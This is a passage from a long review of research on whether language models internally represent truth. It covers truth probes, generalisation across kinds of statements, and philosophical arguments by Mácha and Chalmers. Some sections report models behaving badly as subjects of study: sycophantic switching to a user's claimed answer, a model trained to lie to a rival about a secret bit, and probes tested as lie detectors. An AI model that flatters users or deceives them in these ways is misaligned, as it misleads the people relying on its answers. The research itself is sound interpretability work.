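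The interventions separate truth from probability less clearly. In the 13B model, shifting activations along a direction derived from probable and improbable text had effects of 0.70 and 0.54, which Marks and Tegmark found surprising and could not fully explain. They tested the interventions only on affirmative Spanish translations, where truth and probability almost coincide.

Azaria and Mitchell give examples relevant to whether a probe detects truth or only how often a statement is repeated. OPT-6.7B gave "The Earth is flat" a probability about 18,000 times higher than "The world is round and rotates", partly because the sentence is shorter and probably because the phrase is common online. Their probe scored the false statement 0.03 and the true one 0.62. It also scored "Harry Potter is real" far below "Harry Potter is fictional", although the model gave the false sentence a higher probability.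 These are a few hand-picked sentences, and the probe made mistakes on others. For example, it gave only 0.05 to the true statement "Kevin Durant is basketeer", which uses a rare word for a basketball player.

People often repeat the phrase "the Earth is flat", but few believe it. A probe that detected majority belief would mark it as false, just as a probe that detected truth would, so examples like this cannot rule out that a probe is detecting belief. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that they cannot distinguish "true" from "commonly believed", since all the statements they tested are uncontroversial.

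Some evidence comes from claims that people used to believe. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) trained one probe to detect truth and another to separate falsehoods that people of a past era believed from those they did not. The two probes' directions were almost perpendicular, so whether people once believed a claim made little difference to its position along the truth direction. But this result does not cover what most people believe today, and the paper warns that its truth probe may track how coherent or likely a claim is.

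TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people answer wrongly because of a misconception, is a more direct test. In Vicidomini's study, the single direction for Qwen2.5-1.5B had an AUROC of 0.795 on CounterFact and 0.656 on TruthfulQA. The drop gives some support to the popularity explanation. But if the direction followed popularity alone, and most of the false answers were the popular ones, the TruthfulQA figure should have been below 0.5. *DePass* (2025) found that full linear probes trained on CounterFact and TruthfulQA often exceeded 90% accuracy in the later layers of several Llama and Qwen models. It trained and tested each probe on the same collection, so clues in the answers' wording may have helped.

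Other results suggest that models don't keep truth fully separate from related properties. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) found that models' internal directions for the validity of an argument and the plausibility of a claim overlap considerably, which fits the human tendency to accept bad arguments for believable conclusions. *Believe It or Not* (2025) applied truth probes to models trained on invented facts. The probes often marked the invented facts as true on multiple-choice questions. The results for chats were less clear, because the probes also gave the invented facts high scores in the model before this training.

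Walsh's view predicts this last finding, since the model's internal distinction followed what its training text asserted. But a person who learned history from a dishonest textbook would also believe falsehoods, and nobody would say that she represents only what textbooks contain. Bad training text can make a representation of truth inaccurate.

To separate truth from popularity properly, researchers would need statements of four types:

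| | Most people believe it | Most people doubt it or have never considered it |
|---|---|---|
| True | Paris is in France | Bananas are berries, in the botanical sense |
| False | Lightning never strikes the same place twice | Paris is in Peru |

A popularity probe would mark the claim about lightning as true and the one about bananas as false, while a truth probe would do the opposite. Training on the other two types alone could produce either probe. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) similarly points out that a probe cannot learn to distinguish truth from the answer a model's instructions prescribe if the two always agree in its training examples.

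Even with this test, a probe might be detecting "accepted by scientists" or "easy to verify online" instead of "true", because, as Levinstein and Herrmann point out, researchers can label only statements whose truth they can establish. No set of labelled statements can rule out every such property. This matters less for the dispute with Walsh, because a model that internally distinguished what experts have established from what most people believe would be tracking more than popularity.

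There is therefore strong evidence that probes detect something beyond the wording and probability of the text, at least for simple factual statements in the models tested so far. It is much less certain whether they detect something beyond common belief. The next section covers tests with other kinds of truth, harder statements and different instructions.

### What a successful probe leaves open

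A probe can extract information that the model never uses. Levinstein and Herrmann compare this to forecasting share prices with the help of an uncle who is always wrong. Someone who reverses his predictions will make good forecasts, but the uncle doesn't believe them and will go on buying the wrong shares. Similarly, researchers train a probe to match their labels, and it may do so by combining activations in a way that the model does not.

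Marks and Tegmark's interventions partly answer this worry, because shifting activations along the truth direction changed which statements the model marked as TRUE. However, their prompts asked for that judgment, so the results do not show that the same direction affects what a model writes when someone asks it for cooking advice or a summary of a web page.

Nobody outside Google can run these experiments on the model that recommended glue, because its weights are not public. Gemma models are the most similar models available, and Bürger et al. and Vicidomini both found a truth direction in them. The Google model may well have had one too. If so, it could have represented the glue advice as false and repeated it anyway, or represented it as true because the page recommended it.

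Probes also don't show whether a model has the concept of truth in Davidson's demanding sense. A model could internally sort true statements from false ones, and use the result in every answer, without understanding what makes a statement true.

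## How general the internal distinction is

Most of the successful probes so far worked on short statements of familiar fact. Those results are all compatible with the view that a language model has no *general* notion of true and false. A model might contain separate detectors for correct geography, correct arithmetic and so on, with only researchers' labels in common. The rival view is that a model has one distinction between true and false, which it applies well to familiar material and badly to the rest.

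If a model has only narrow detectors, a probe trained on one kind of statement should do no better than chance on another. If the model has one general distinction between true and false, the probe should still work on new kinds of statement, though less well as they become harder or stranger. Changing the activations along the shared direction should then also affect the model's answers on every subject.

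### Five kinds of truth

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tested these predictions on Llama 3.3 70B, a post-trained model from Meta. They collected true and false statements of five kinds:

- definitional, such as "A triangle has three sides"
- empirical, such as the temperature at which water boils
- logical, such as "If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C"
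- fictional, such as "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor"
- ethical, in which the model's reply calls an action wrong or not wrong

A probe trained on any one of the five kinds of statement separated true from false well in the other four. For example, a probe trained on definitions had an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical facts.

This is good evidence that the model represents something the five kinds of statement share, but that something may not be truth. The collection counts "Peter Pan can fly" as true, although Peter Pan is fictional, and its ethical labels follow common moral judgment. As with the earlier probes, a detector for what people accept would perform just as well.

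Ying and colleagues then tested sycophancy, the tendency of a model to tell users what they want to hear. They asked the model multiple-choice science questions, then asked them again with a message from a user who claimed expertise, often a doctorate, and stated an answer. The model switched to the user's answer in 8.5% of cases. Probes trained on the five kinds of truth could hardly distinguish these switched answers from answers the model had kept, with an AUROC of about 0.55. Probes trained on the sycophancy data scored above 0.95, so the activations did contain the difference.

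Ying and colleagues call the switched answers lies, which assumes that the model still represented its first answer as right. But what the model represented as true may have changed, much as a student may honestly change her mind when a professor disagrees. If so, a probe that detects what the model represents as true should score the new answer as true, and that score is not a failure. The model switched less often when it was confident or when its first answer was correct, which fits either explanation.

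In another test, the prompt told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world. Ying and colleagues labelled true statements as lies because they went against this request, so a probe that detected literal truth should have an AUROC near 0, and one that detected whether the model followed the prompt should score near 1. The probes trained on ordinary truths again scored close to chance, so they detected neither property reliably under this prompt.

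### What a failed transfer can show

A single probe trained on all of these collections performed well on each one. Ying and colleagues conclude that the model does have a general direction, and that the earlier probes failed because their training had not isolated it.

The early probes that failed on sentences containing "not" did so because they mixed the general truth direction with one that reverses in negated sentences. A probe trained on facts could likewise mix the general direction with one that makes it misclassify replies to users.

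*The Truth Was Never Gone* describes a Gemma 2 9B model that was rewarded in training for telling an ally the value of a secret bit, 0 or 1, and telling a rival the opposite. A probe fitted only to conversations with allies had an AUROC of 0.006 on conversations with rivals, as if the model had reversed its representation of the truth. A probe fitted to both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations. But the prompt stated the bit, so the second probe may only have read a stored copy of it.

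The argument removes an objection to a general notion of truth but does not show that models have one. Suppose a model has only two activations. The first distinguishes only true facts from false ones, and the second only true replies to users from false ones. Each is higher for the true ones. A probe trained on facts then fails on replies, while one trained on both can succeed by adding the two activations. Success after joint training is therefore compatible with two unrelated detectors as well as with a general notion.

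Another problem with using the joint probe as evidence about truth is that it did not detect literal truth in every context. To succeed on the dishonest-person prompts, it had to give false statements the scores it gave true ones elsewhere.

A better test uses subjects that were missing from the training data, as the transfers among the five kinds of truth do. Ying and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Junteng Liu and others, in which probes trained on one dataset lost about 25% of their accuracy elsewhere, but those trained on more than 40 datasets did well across tasks.

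Another argument for many notions relied on geometry. Earlier researchers had found that truth directions from different tasks were almost perpendicular, and some concluded that the model used a separate notion for each task. Ying and colleagues showed that this measure is misleading, because a model's activations vary along relatively few of their thousands of dimensions. They used a similarity that gives more weight to the dimensions that vary:

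similarity(a, b) = aᵀΣb / (√(aᵀΣa) × √(bᵀΣb))

Here a and b are the two probes' directions, and Σ describes how the activations vary together in the test data. Across pairs of datasets, this similarity accounted for 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56% for the ordinary angle. The close fit is partly expected, because the formula gives the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test statements. But it shows that two directions can be nearly perpendicular and still sort statements the same way.

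Ying and colleagues also found evidence against a single direction. They erased from the activations the information that separated true from false for one kind of truth, then trained a new probe on each of the other kinds. Each probe still worked perfectly on its own kind, which would be impossible if all five kinds shared a single direction. In a separate analysis, they removed the directions that worked across many collections. What remained still separated true from false within each collection, but was close to useless outside it. They conclude that a model contains general truth directions, specific ones, and others in between that cover some kinds of truth but not others.

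### Facts to recall and facts to work out

A model can recall from its training that Paris is in France, but it has to calculate whether (37 + 15) / (12 − 8) = 13. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* compared these two kinds of truth in four Llama and Gemma models with two to nine billion weights. The main results come from Llama 3.1 8B.

Probes separated true from false almost perfectly on the simplest tasks, which used single facts about cities, their negations, and pairs of facts joined by "and". Harder statements, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany" followed by five names, required counting. A probe trained on these statements had an AUROC of 0.82. A probe trained on a version with only two cities, which a model can judge without really counting, scored just 0.57 on the five-city statements.

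Arithmetic showed the same pattern. Probes worked well on sums with one operation but much less well on sums with two or three. Probes trained on sums with two operations had an AUROC below 0.65 on sums with three.

Part of this decline probably comes from the model's inability to work out the answers rather than from a missing notion of truth. A person who cannot do a long sum in her head also cannot say whether a stated answer is right, though she still understands what "right" means. But inability does not explain the whole decline, because the score of 0.82 on five cities shows that the activations contained a good deal of information about the right answer that the two-city probe could not use.

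The same experiments include one of the better results supporting a shared distinction. A probe trained only on one-operation sums, at layer 25 of 32, had an average AUROC of 0.96 on the three simple city tasks. When the prompt first asked whether the statement was correct, the figure rose to 1.0, and probes trained on two-operation sums reached 0.96. Sums and cities have almost no wording in common, so this transfer would not be expected if the model had only narrow detectors for separate subjects.

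The results also depend on the layer. Probes trained on plain statements about cities classified them almost perfectly from layer 4, but between layers 4 and 10 they got almost all the negated versions wrong. At layer 7, the direction that reverses with "not" explained about 38% of the variation related to truth, and the direction that stays the same explained about 10%. The two explained about the same amount at layer 12, where Bürger and colleagues had worked, and the stable direction dominated in later layers. Their two-dimensional picture therefore seems to capture an intermediate stage of the computation. A researcher who looked only at layer 7 would find something like a detector for plausible pairings of words, but might find something much closer to truth at layer 20.

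### Changes of wording

A general notion of truth should depend on what a statement means, not how it is written. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, tested this in ten models with 1 billion to 70 billion weights. They added typing errors and stray punctuation to statements, rearranged them into the word order of Yoda from *Star Wars*, and translated them into French and Spanish. They also negated statements and swapped their true and false labels to match.

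They trained new probes on the altered statements, so a poor score suggested that the activations themselves no longer separated true from false as clearly. The old probes could have scored poorly just because they had learned the wrong direction from the original wording.

The study measured how unfamiliar a statement was by its perplexity, which is high when a model gives the actual words low probabilities. If a model gave every token a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity would be 20. On simple statements in their original form, probes of Llama 3.1 8B had an AUROC of at least 0.96. The scores fell as perplexity rose, about four times as steeply for exam questions as for simple statements. Questions the model answered correctly in their original form were no more robust than the rest.

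The results for typing errors are weak evidence against a notion of truth, because a reader who can't make out a sentence can't judge whether it is true. The results for translation are stronger evidence, because translated statements were no more surprising to the model by this measure, yet true and false became much harder to separate. If the distinction depended only on meaning, an accurate translation should have made little difference. Errors by the translation software may explain some of this difficulty.

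Two other results better support a general notion. Negation did almost no harm to the probes' performance once their training data included negated examples, so the earlier failures came from the probes rather than the models. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) also found that changing the register of medical text, such as its formality, left the truth direction largely intact. Switching to a different collection of medical questions did cause failures.

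Larger models were not clearly better. Of the models Haller and colleagues compared, Llama 3.1 70B lost the most separation between true and false statements, while Gemma 3 4B lost hardly any. But when they asked Llama models directly whether statements were true, the larger ones were slightly more robust. The internal result for the 70B model may be partly due to the difficulty of fitting a probe to so many activations.

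### Statements that are neither true nor false

Most probes have to label every statement as true or false. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, tested probes on sentences such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", in which both names are invented. Probes trained on true and false statements often labeled these sentences true or false with high confidence. This could make a model appear to have beliefs about places that do not exist.

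Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad instead trained separate probes for "true", "false" and "neither" in 16 models with roughly 3 to 14 billion weights. They combined these into a three-way classifier, which performed better than the two-way probes and transferred better between cities, medicines and word definitions. A model's activations therefore distinguish claims about unknown things from claims that conflict with what it learned.

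They also conclude that truth and falsehood are not simple opposites in these models, because the "true" and "false" directions did not point in exactly opposite ways. But a model with a single axis from false to true could also explain this. Suppose the model has a second axis that runs from unfamiliar to familiar. A probe that separates true statements from everything else would detect "true and familiar", and a probe for false statements would detect "false and familiar". Their directions would share the familiar part, so they would not be opposites.

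In *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) used the same models and subjects and added claims from fiction. They trained a probe to separate true statements from all others, then retrained it with invented or fictional statements also labelled true. If those statements lie far from the boundary between true and not true, the retrained probe should still judge the actually true statements much as before.

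Counting the invented statements as true changed about 5% of these judgments for cities, 12% for medicines and 41% for word definitions. Counting the fictional statements as true changed about 1% for cities and medicines and under 10% for definitions. For comparison, adding random numbers instead of real activations changed about 7% of the judgments about definitions.

Dies and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar claims disrupt a model's representation of truth, but their experiment changed only the researchers' labels, and the model's activations stayed the same. The results show that a model's activations for plausible claims about invented things are close to those for true claims, especially when the claims are definitions. Some of the real definitions concern words as rare as "towner", so they may have been almost as unfamiliar to the models as the invented ones.

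Dies and colleagues found that fictional statements form a group of their own, far from ordinary facts. This seems to conflict with the finding that probes transfer between fictional and empirical truths, but both can be right. Suppose a probe gives true facts an average score of 10 and false ones 6, while true statements about fiction average 4 and false ones 0. It ranks true above false within each group, so both AUROCs are high. But it also ranks a false statement about France above a true one about Frodo. An AUROC calculated separately for each subject doesn't measure whether one threshold would work for all of them, so a high score on each subject doesn't fully demonstrate a single notion of truth.

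### The surrounding text

The glue answer depended on a web page in the model's input, so it matters how surrounding text affects the internal distinction. In *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024), Schouten, Bloem and colleagues studied this in Llama 2 models and the open model OLMo 7B. They placed a premise before the statement they were testing. For example, they described a picture as showing four children playing in water, then recorded how a probe scored the claim that the children were wet.

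On school science questions, a probe of Llama 2 7B gave the tested answers an average probability of 0.50 with no premise. A supporting premise raised this to 0.78, and a contradicting one lowered it to 0.24. A useful notion of truth should respond this way, since related information makes a claim more or less credible.

The same probe also responded to irrelevant text. Replacing the premise with random characters moved its score about as much as the real premise did, and an unrelated premise moved it nearly as much. Training the probe on examples with premises roughly halved the problem.

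Schouten and colleagues also asked whether a model accepts a premise because it is stated in the text or relies on its own assessment. The post-trained version of OLMo tended more than the original to accept what was stated in the text, even when this conflicted with its own assessment. If Google's model behaved similarly, the Reddit comment might have changed how it represented the glue advice, rather than overriding a correct internal judgment, but nobody has tested this.

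Longer conversations cause a different problem. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025), in *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, turned 5,202 true and false statements into conversations with an assistant, using two models with eight billion weights. Probes trained on isolated statements transferred well to short conversations that ended with the statement, but poorly to conversations that continued after it.

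Ending the input with a fixed phrase that asked the model to consider truth and lies in the conversation greatly improved the results, and even an irrelevant phrase about counting letters helped somewhat. The probes looked only at the end of the input, where the model may no longer need to represent whether an earlier statement was true. Much of this failure therefore seems to come from where the researchers looked rather than from the model losing the distinction, though it would still be a problem for anyone who wanted a reliable lie detector.

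Post-training may also make the distinction less general. Ying and colleagues found that probes trained on ordinary truths had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic answers in the base versions of Llama 8B and 70B, but only 0.59 in the 8B chat model and 0.62 in the 70B chat model. In Qwen models, the directions also became less similar after post-training, but only when the probes were trained with a different setting. Teaching a model to be a helpful assistant may therefore separate agreement with a user from its representation of ordinary facts.

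### One notion or many

A notion of truth would matter little if it never affected a model's answers, so Ying and colleagues also tested whether their directions influence what a model writes. They gave Llama 3.1 8B about a thousand factual questions and compared the probabilities it assigned to the correct answer and to a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. They then shifted the model's activations along various truth directions and measured how much the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities changed.

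Directions specific to one collection improved the figure by 0.05 on average, while the general direction reduced it by 0.07. Both effects are small. If the correct answer started out 10 times as probable as the wrong one, the specific directions would raise that ratio to about 10.5, and the general direction would lower it to about 9.3.

This counts against the idea that the model relies on a general notion when it answers factual questions. Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction may be only a sum of specific ones, and that the model uses just the specific ones. The joint probe would then be a combination of separate detectors, as in the example with two unrelated ones. They also offer a less damaging explanation, which is that their general direction came partly from sycophancy data, which have little to do with factual questions. The sycophancy-specific direction reduced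 the figure even more. A general direction derived only from factual subjects might have helped.

Results from Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad fit that explanation. Shifting activations along their "true" direction changed the probability of correct answers differently from the probability of random alternatives. The direction also transferred between subjects better than the others they compared. But they measured its effect within each of their three collections of simple facts, so they did not show that one direction governs every kind of answer. Interventions by Schouten and colleagues also give partial support. When they moved a premise towards "false", the probability that the probe gave to a conclusion that followed from it fell by up to about 10 percentage points. This suggests that the model uses its assessment of one sentence in assessing another, though the measure was again the probe's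 output and not the model's written answer.

The shared notion may also exist without lying along a single direction. In *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, Bhandari, Harshith and colleagues (2026) studied three small models' answers to trivia questions. A probe can often predict whether an answer is right from clues such as its length. To prevent this, they added the word "True" or "False" after each answer and trained the probe to say whether the added word was appropriate. Right and wrong answers appeared equally often with each word, so neither the answer's length nor the added word could predict this on its own.

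Small neural networks trained in this way on one set of questions had AUROCs of 0.68 to 0.74 on a second set and 0.57 to 0.68 on a third, which asks about obscure people and things. These scores are modest, but better than chance and usually better than those of linear probes. In Gemma 2 2B, the networks still worked on the obscure questions when the researchers kept only the 256 main dimensions of the activations, but not when they kept only 16. If this signal is a notion of truth, it is spread over many dimensions. Bhandari and colleagues acknowledge that their networks might have combined the added word with clues in the answer, in which case the old shortcuts could still explain part of the result.

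A probe trained on sums can also sort statements about cities, so the tested models do not rely on fully separate detectors for each subject. They do not rely on a single direction for truth either, because researchers could erase one kind of truth and leave the others intact. At present, the models are best described as having a shared distinction that covers many simple statements, along with more specialised ones. There is much stronger evidence for the criticism that they have no distinction that holds in every context than for the claim that they have none beyond a single subject. The first criticism is also the relevant one for the glue answer, where the problem was context.

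Most of these experiments used models with 14 billion weights or fewer, and none used the strongest systems of late 2026. It is unclear whether larger models have a more unified notion of true and false. In Garg's review of Marks and Tegmark's results, a probe trained on "larger than" statements classified only 7% of "smaller than" statements correctly in a 13B model. The figure rose to 55% in a 70B model, which is still close to guessing.

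## The argument that language models are built without a place for truth

The *argument from construction* has the same conclusion as the argument from failure, but it is based on how developers build language models, not on mistakes the models make. Murray Shanahan gave a version of it in 2022, two years before the glue answer. Levinstein and Herrmann quote his claim that a bare language model "has no notion of truth or falsehood, properly speaking". He reasoned that the model only calculates which words are likely to follow which, so its internal workings cannot be sensitive to whether those words are true.

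### Mácha's version of the argument

The philosopher Jakub Mácha (2026), in *Language Without Propositions*, starts from a remark that the psychologist Steven Pinker made to the biologist Richard Dawkins in June 2025. Pinker said that language models hallucinate for a systematic reason. They blend things that tend to occur together in their training text, and "there's nothing in there corresponding to a proposition". A proposition is what a sentence states, so "Snow is white" and its German translation express the same one. Mácha's argument runs roughly as follows:

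1. A language model represents meaning at the level of tokens, each of which gets its meaning from its relations to other tokens. It has no proper representation of propositions.
2. Propositions are what can be true or false. The token "Paris" is neither.
3. So the model contains nothing that it could represent as true or false.
4. A system can reliably avoid stating falsehoods only if it represents truth.
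5. So language models hallucinate, and better training data will not cure them.

Mácha's argument depends largely on what he counts as representing a proposition. He requires a separate unit that can combine with others and has a definite truth value or probability. Engineers must be able to find and change this unit without disturbing the rest. Training or design must also link it to a state of affairs that can be checked, or to a good substitute such as a curated database.

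Mácha's best evidence that current models lack such units comes from attempts to correct the models' errors. In one experiment he cites, a model gave Namibia's capital as "Namibia", and researchers edited it to answer "Windhoek". The edit also made the model less likely to name Moscow as the capital of Russia. Mácha infers that a model has no dedicated place to store a fact, so changing one fact distorts others.

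### Bad sources and missing representations

Mácha separates two problems. The *truth source problem* is that nothing a model receives is a reliable guide to what is true. Its training text contains errors, its users may be mistaken or try to mislead it, and the web pages that a search component adds are no more reliable. The *truth representation problem* is that the model could not represent a proposition as true even if every source were perfect. Mácha considers the two problems independent. A model trained only on truths might still recombine their words into falsehoods, and a model that could represent truth would gain little from that ability if it received no truths.

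His argument concerns the second problem. He concentrates on *confabulations*, confident claims that appear nowhere in the training data, and sets aside falsehoods that a model copies from its sources. The glue answer was copied from a web page, so it falls outside his argument. ChatGPT's invented story about the film critic Mark Kermode is a much better example of a confabulation.

Dawkins asked Pinker why a model couldn't look things up on Google, and Pinker replied that hybrid systems now do. Mácha thinks such systems leave the representation problem unsolved. AI Overviews is a hybrid system, and it made an error about Yo-Yo Ma even though his name was on the website it linked to. That error fits Mácha's view better than the glue answer does.

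### Whether models represent only tokens

Premise 2 is the least controversial. Mácha grants that maps and pictures can also be accurate or inaccurate, but this matters little for systems that mainly handle text.

Premise 4 is plausible for a system that constantly writes new sentences, although a printed encyclopedia can be reliable without representing truth. But Mácha says only that representing truth is necessary for avoiding hallucination, so a model that represented truth could still hallucinate for other reasons, such as training that rewards guessing. A model's hallucinations therefore don't show that it doesn't represent truth, and the argument needs separate support for premise 1.

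Premise 1 describes a language model's input better than the processing that follows. The tokens start out as separate vectors, or lists of numbers, but by the end of a sentence the vector for the full stop can carry information about the whole statement, which truth probes depend on.

Other probes recover the content of a sentence. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, describes work by Jiahai Feng, Stuart Russell and Jacob Steinhardt on short texts about people and the countries they live in. One probe detected names in a model's activations, another detected countries, and a third matched names to countries using a part of the activations where paired items have similar values. Together, the probes recovered the proposition that Greg lives in Italy, not just the words "Greg" and "Italy". The method works only for simple sentences of a kind the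 researchers chose in advance.

Mácha knows about such research, and writes that models do represent atomic propositions, the basic ones from which others are built, but spread each of them over a vast number of vectors. Premise 3 follows if models have no representation of propositions at all, but not if their representations are merely spread out and entangled. A model may still represent a fact that is hard to edit without side effects, just as people have beliefs that are presumably not stored in separate compartments of the brain.

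He also mistakenly says that the middle layers of a model, where researchers have located some factual associations, form during post-training. Pre-training adjusts the weights of every layer, and the best-known study of these associations found them in GPT-J, a model that had no post-training.

### Why a text predictor might track truth

Shanahan's version starts from what a model does, which is predict text, and draws a conclusion about what its internal workings can be sensitive to. Levinstein and Herrmann reply that this confuses a goal with the means of reaching it. An investor may care only about her returns, but she still needs beliefs about companies to make money. In standard decision theory, a rational agent combines probabilities, which represent its beliefs, with utilities, which represent what it cares about, and picks the option with the highest expected utility. Such an agent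 can value accurate beliefs purely because they are useful.

Predicting text could create a similar need. Levinstein and Herrmann compare it to predicting coin tosses. A forecaster sees only heads and tails, but she predicts better if she estimates the coin's bias, which she cannot see. A language model might likewise predict words better by tracking unseen facts about the world that produced the text, including whether a statement is true.

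This shows only that a predictor could track truth. Levinstein and Herrmann cite evolutionary models in which an organism benefits from misperceiving its situation, and others in which learning about the environment is not worth the effort. They conclude that whether language models have beliefs is largely an empirical question. They also leave part of the sceptics' case unanswered, since a sceptic could accept that a model tracks something useful but deny that what it tracks can be true or false.

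### A small model that learned the distinction

In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025), Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues investigated how predicting text could teach a model to separate true from false. They suggest that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. For example, a writer who says that the Moon landing was a hoax is more likely than most to add that the Earth is flat. A model that detects the first falsehood can therefore better predict the second.

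They tested this with a very small, single-layer transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models. Each training example consisted of two statements, each pairing a subject with an attribute, such as "the capital of France" with "Paris". Both attributes were correct in a proportion ρ of the examples and random in the rest. The two kinds of example did not differ in style, so the model could only detect a false first statement by comparing it with what it had memorised.

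Suppose that ρ is 0.8 and there are 500 possible attributes. A model that ignores whether the first statement is true should give the correct second attribute a probability of about 80% every time. A model that checks the first statement can give it a probability near 100% after a true statement and only 0.2% after a false one. Training measures prediction error by the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. With a very large number of attributes, checking reduces the average error on the second attribute by

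H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂ (1 − ρ)

This comes to 0.72 bits when 80% of the examples are true (ρ = 0.8), reaches its maximum of 1 bit when half are true, and falls to 0.08 bits when 99% are. Training pushes a model towards whatever lowers its error, so in this setting it rewards separating true statements from false ones, even though nobody labels them.

Ravfogel and colleagues also worked out how the simplest version of the model does this. The first subject contributes a vector that points towards the attribute the model has memorised for it, and the attribute that actually appears contributes a vector that points away from that attribute. These two vectors cancel if the statement is true. Otherwise they leave a remainder, as does a similar pair of vectors for the subject. The model then rescales the total to a standard length, so a large remainder makes everything else in the total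 weaker.

To simplify, suppose the evidence for the second attribute is a vector of length 1. After a true statement the remainder is 0, so rescaling leaves the evidence at full strength. After a false statement the remainder has length 2 and is perpendicular to the evidence, so the total has length √5. Rescaling the total to length 1 reduces the evidence to 1/√5, or about 45% of its original strength. The model becomes less confident in the correct second attribute, as it should if the next statement is probably false too.

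In a fuller version, Ravfogel and colleagues let training adjust every part of the model and made 99% of the examples true. The model learned in two phases. It memorised the facts within about 1,000 batches of examples, but it still predicted the correct second attribute as confidently after a false statement as after a true one. After about 7,500 batches, it abruptly began to separate true from false internally, and at roughly the same time it began to lower its confidence after false statements. Small transformers trained on paired English sentences from CounterFact, each on one kind of fact, went through the same two phases.

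The fuller version learned the separation when 99.9% of the training examples were true, but never when all of them were. This complicates Mácha's claim that his two problems are independent. Falsehoods in the training text make it a worse source of truth, but they may also lead a model to represent the difference between true and false.

Llama 3 8B, a model trained on ordinary text, behaved partly as the theory predicts. When asked what language someone speaks, it gave the correct answer about 4.5 times as much probability after two true statements as after two false ones. When the researchers shifted its activations from false towards true, the correct answer tended to become more probable, even after false statements.

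The evidence that falsehoods cluster in real text is weaker. In 2,913 news articles, two events from the same article both carried the label "certainly false" about twice as often as chance would predict. But these labels record whether an article presents an event as having happened. If an article accurately reported that a strike did not take place, the strike would be labeled "certainly false", so the result is little evidence that false statements cluster.

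A more serious limit is that, in the small model's world, the "true" attribute is the one that usually accompanies a subject in the training data. Mácha cites research showing that large text collections repeat the myth that people use only 10% of their brains much more often than they correct it. The mechanism that Ravfogel and colleagues describe would, on its own, mark that myth as true. The experiment therefore refutes the claim that a text predictor cannot internally separate true statements from false ones, but is consistent with Toby Walsh's view that such systems know only what is popular.

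It also shows that a model can use the distinction between true and false without favoring true answers. After a false statement, the small model used its internal separation of the two to make the correct answer *less* likely, because that improved its predictions.

### Chalmers on beliefs in unreliable systems

Mácha's main opponent is the philosopher David Chalmers, who wants researchers to describe AI systems in terms of *propositional attitudes*, such as believing that it is hot outside or wanting it to be. He argues that researchers need to identify more than the concepts active in a system, because "kill" and "humans" are both active whether the system represents "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". They also need to identify the system's attitude to the proposition, since it might represent an earthquake as something that has happened or as something to bring about.

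Chalmers proposes *thought logging* as a long-term goal. A program would list a system's most important attitudes as they occur. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning and an 80% confidence that moving the queen will achieve it. To avoid disputes about whether machines have minds, he uses a broad notion of attitude under which even a thermostat represents the current temperature and has a target.

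Chalmers considers two objections that resemble the arguments from failure and from construction. The first is that AI systems are too unreliable to have beliefs. He replies that people are often wrong too. If a model consistently gives the right answer, that suggests it has a true belief, and if it consistently gives the same wrong answer, a false one. If its answer changes with the wording of the question, it has no stable belief on that subject, though it may have stable beliefs on other subjects.

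The second objection is that developers train language models to predict words, not to value truth. Chalmers replies that post-training may reward true answers, though imperfectly. He adds that even without such rewards, the best possible prediction of text may require mostly true beliefs about the world.

Mácha thinks that "best possible prediction" can mean either finding the most probable words, which requires no beliefs about the world, or finding the true words, which is a different task. He is right that the two tasks can conflict. He notes that text collections from before 2020 called Pluto the ninth planet more often than a dwarf planet. But the investor example and the small transformer show that a system can need information about truth even when its only task is to find probable words. A model might represent a common claim as false and still predict that people will repeat it.

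His other criticism draws on Donald Davidson's *principle of charity*. Davidson held that an interpreter can treat a speaker as having beliefs only if most of them are true and consistent by the interpreter's own standards. Individual errors make sense only against that background. Mácha argues that hallucinations are too pervasive for language models to meet this condition. He adds that a person's mistakes occur within a system of beliefs that she can use to justify what she says, whereas a model produces true and false sentences by the same statistical process.

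The appeal to charity makes the argument from construction depend on error rates after all, and those rates don't support it. In February 2026 AI Overviews answered 91% of a set of difficult factual questions correctly, which is hard to describe as massive falsity. Inconsistency is better evidence for the argument, since rewording a question can change a model's answer. The point that a single process produces both true and false answers is also weak, because human memory produces both accurate and false recollections.

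Chalmers is cautious about what researchers can currently detect. For instance, they have edited a model so that it places the Eiffel Tower in Rome and advises tourists to fly there. But given the words "Rome has a tower called", the edited model doesn't continue with "the Eiffel Tower". The edit seems to have changed something less robust than a belief about where the tower is. This supports Mácha's complaint that current models store facts badly, but not his conclusion that they don't represent facts at all.

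### Mácha's proposal

Mácha suggests that developers build propositions into the lowest level of a model, where tokens now are. Ideally, each vector would stand for one atomic proposition, and an engineer could change one vector without affecting the others. He takes the idea from Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Tractatus*, in which the truth of one atomic proposition never determines the truth of another.

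He presents this as a research programme and doesn't claim that anyone can build it yet. One obstacle is that there would be far more propositions than the roughly 50,000 tokens he says models now handle. The limit is much tighter if the vectors must also be perpendicular, as he proposes, because a space has only as many mutually perpendicular directions as dimensions. A model the size of Llama 3 8B, with 4,096 activations per token at each layer, would have room for 4,096 atomic propositions.

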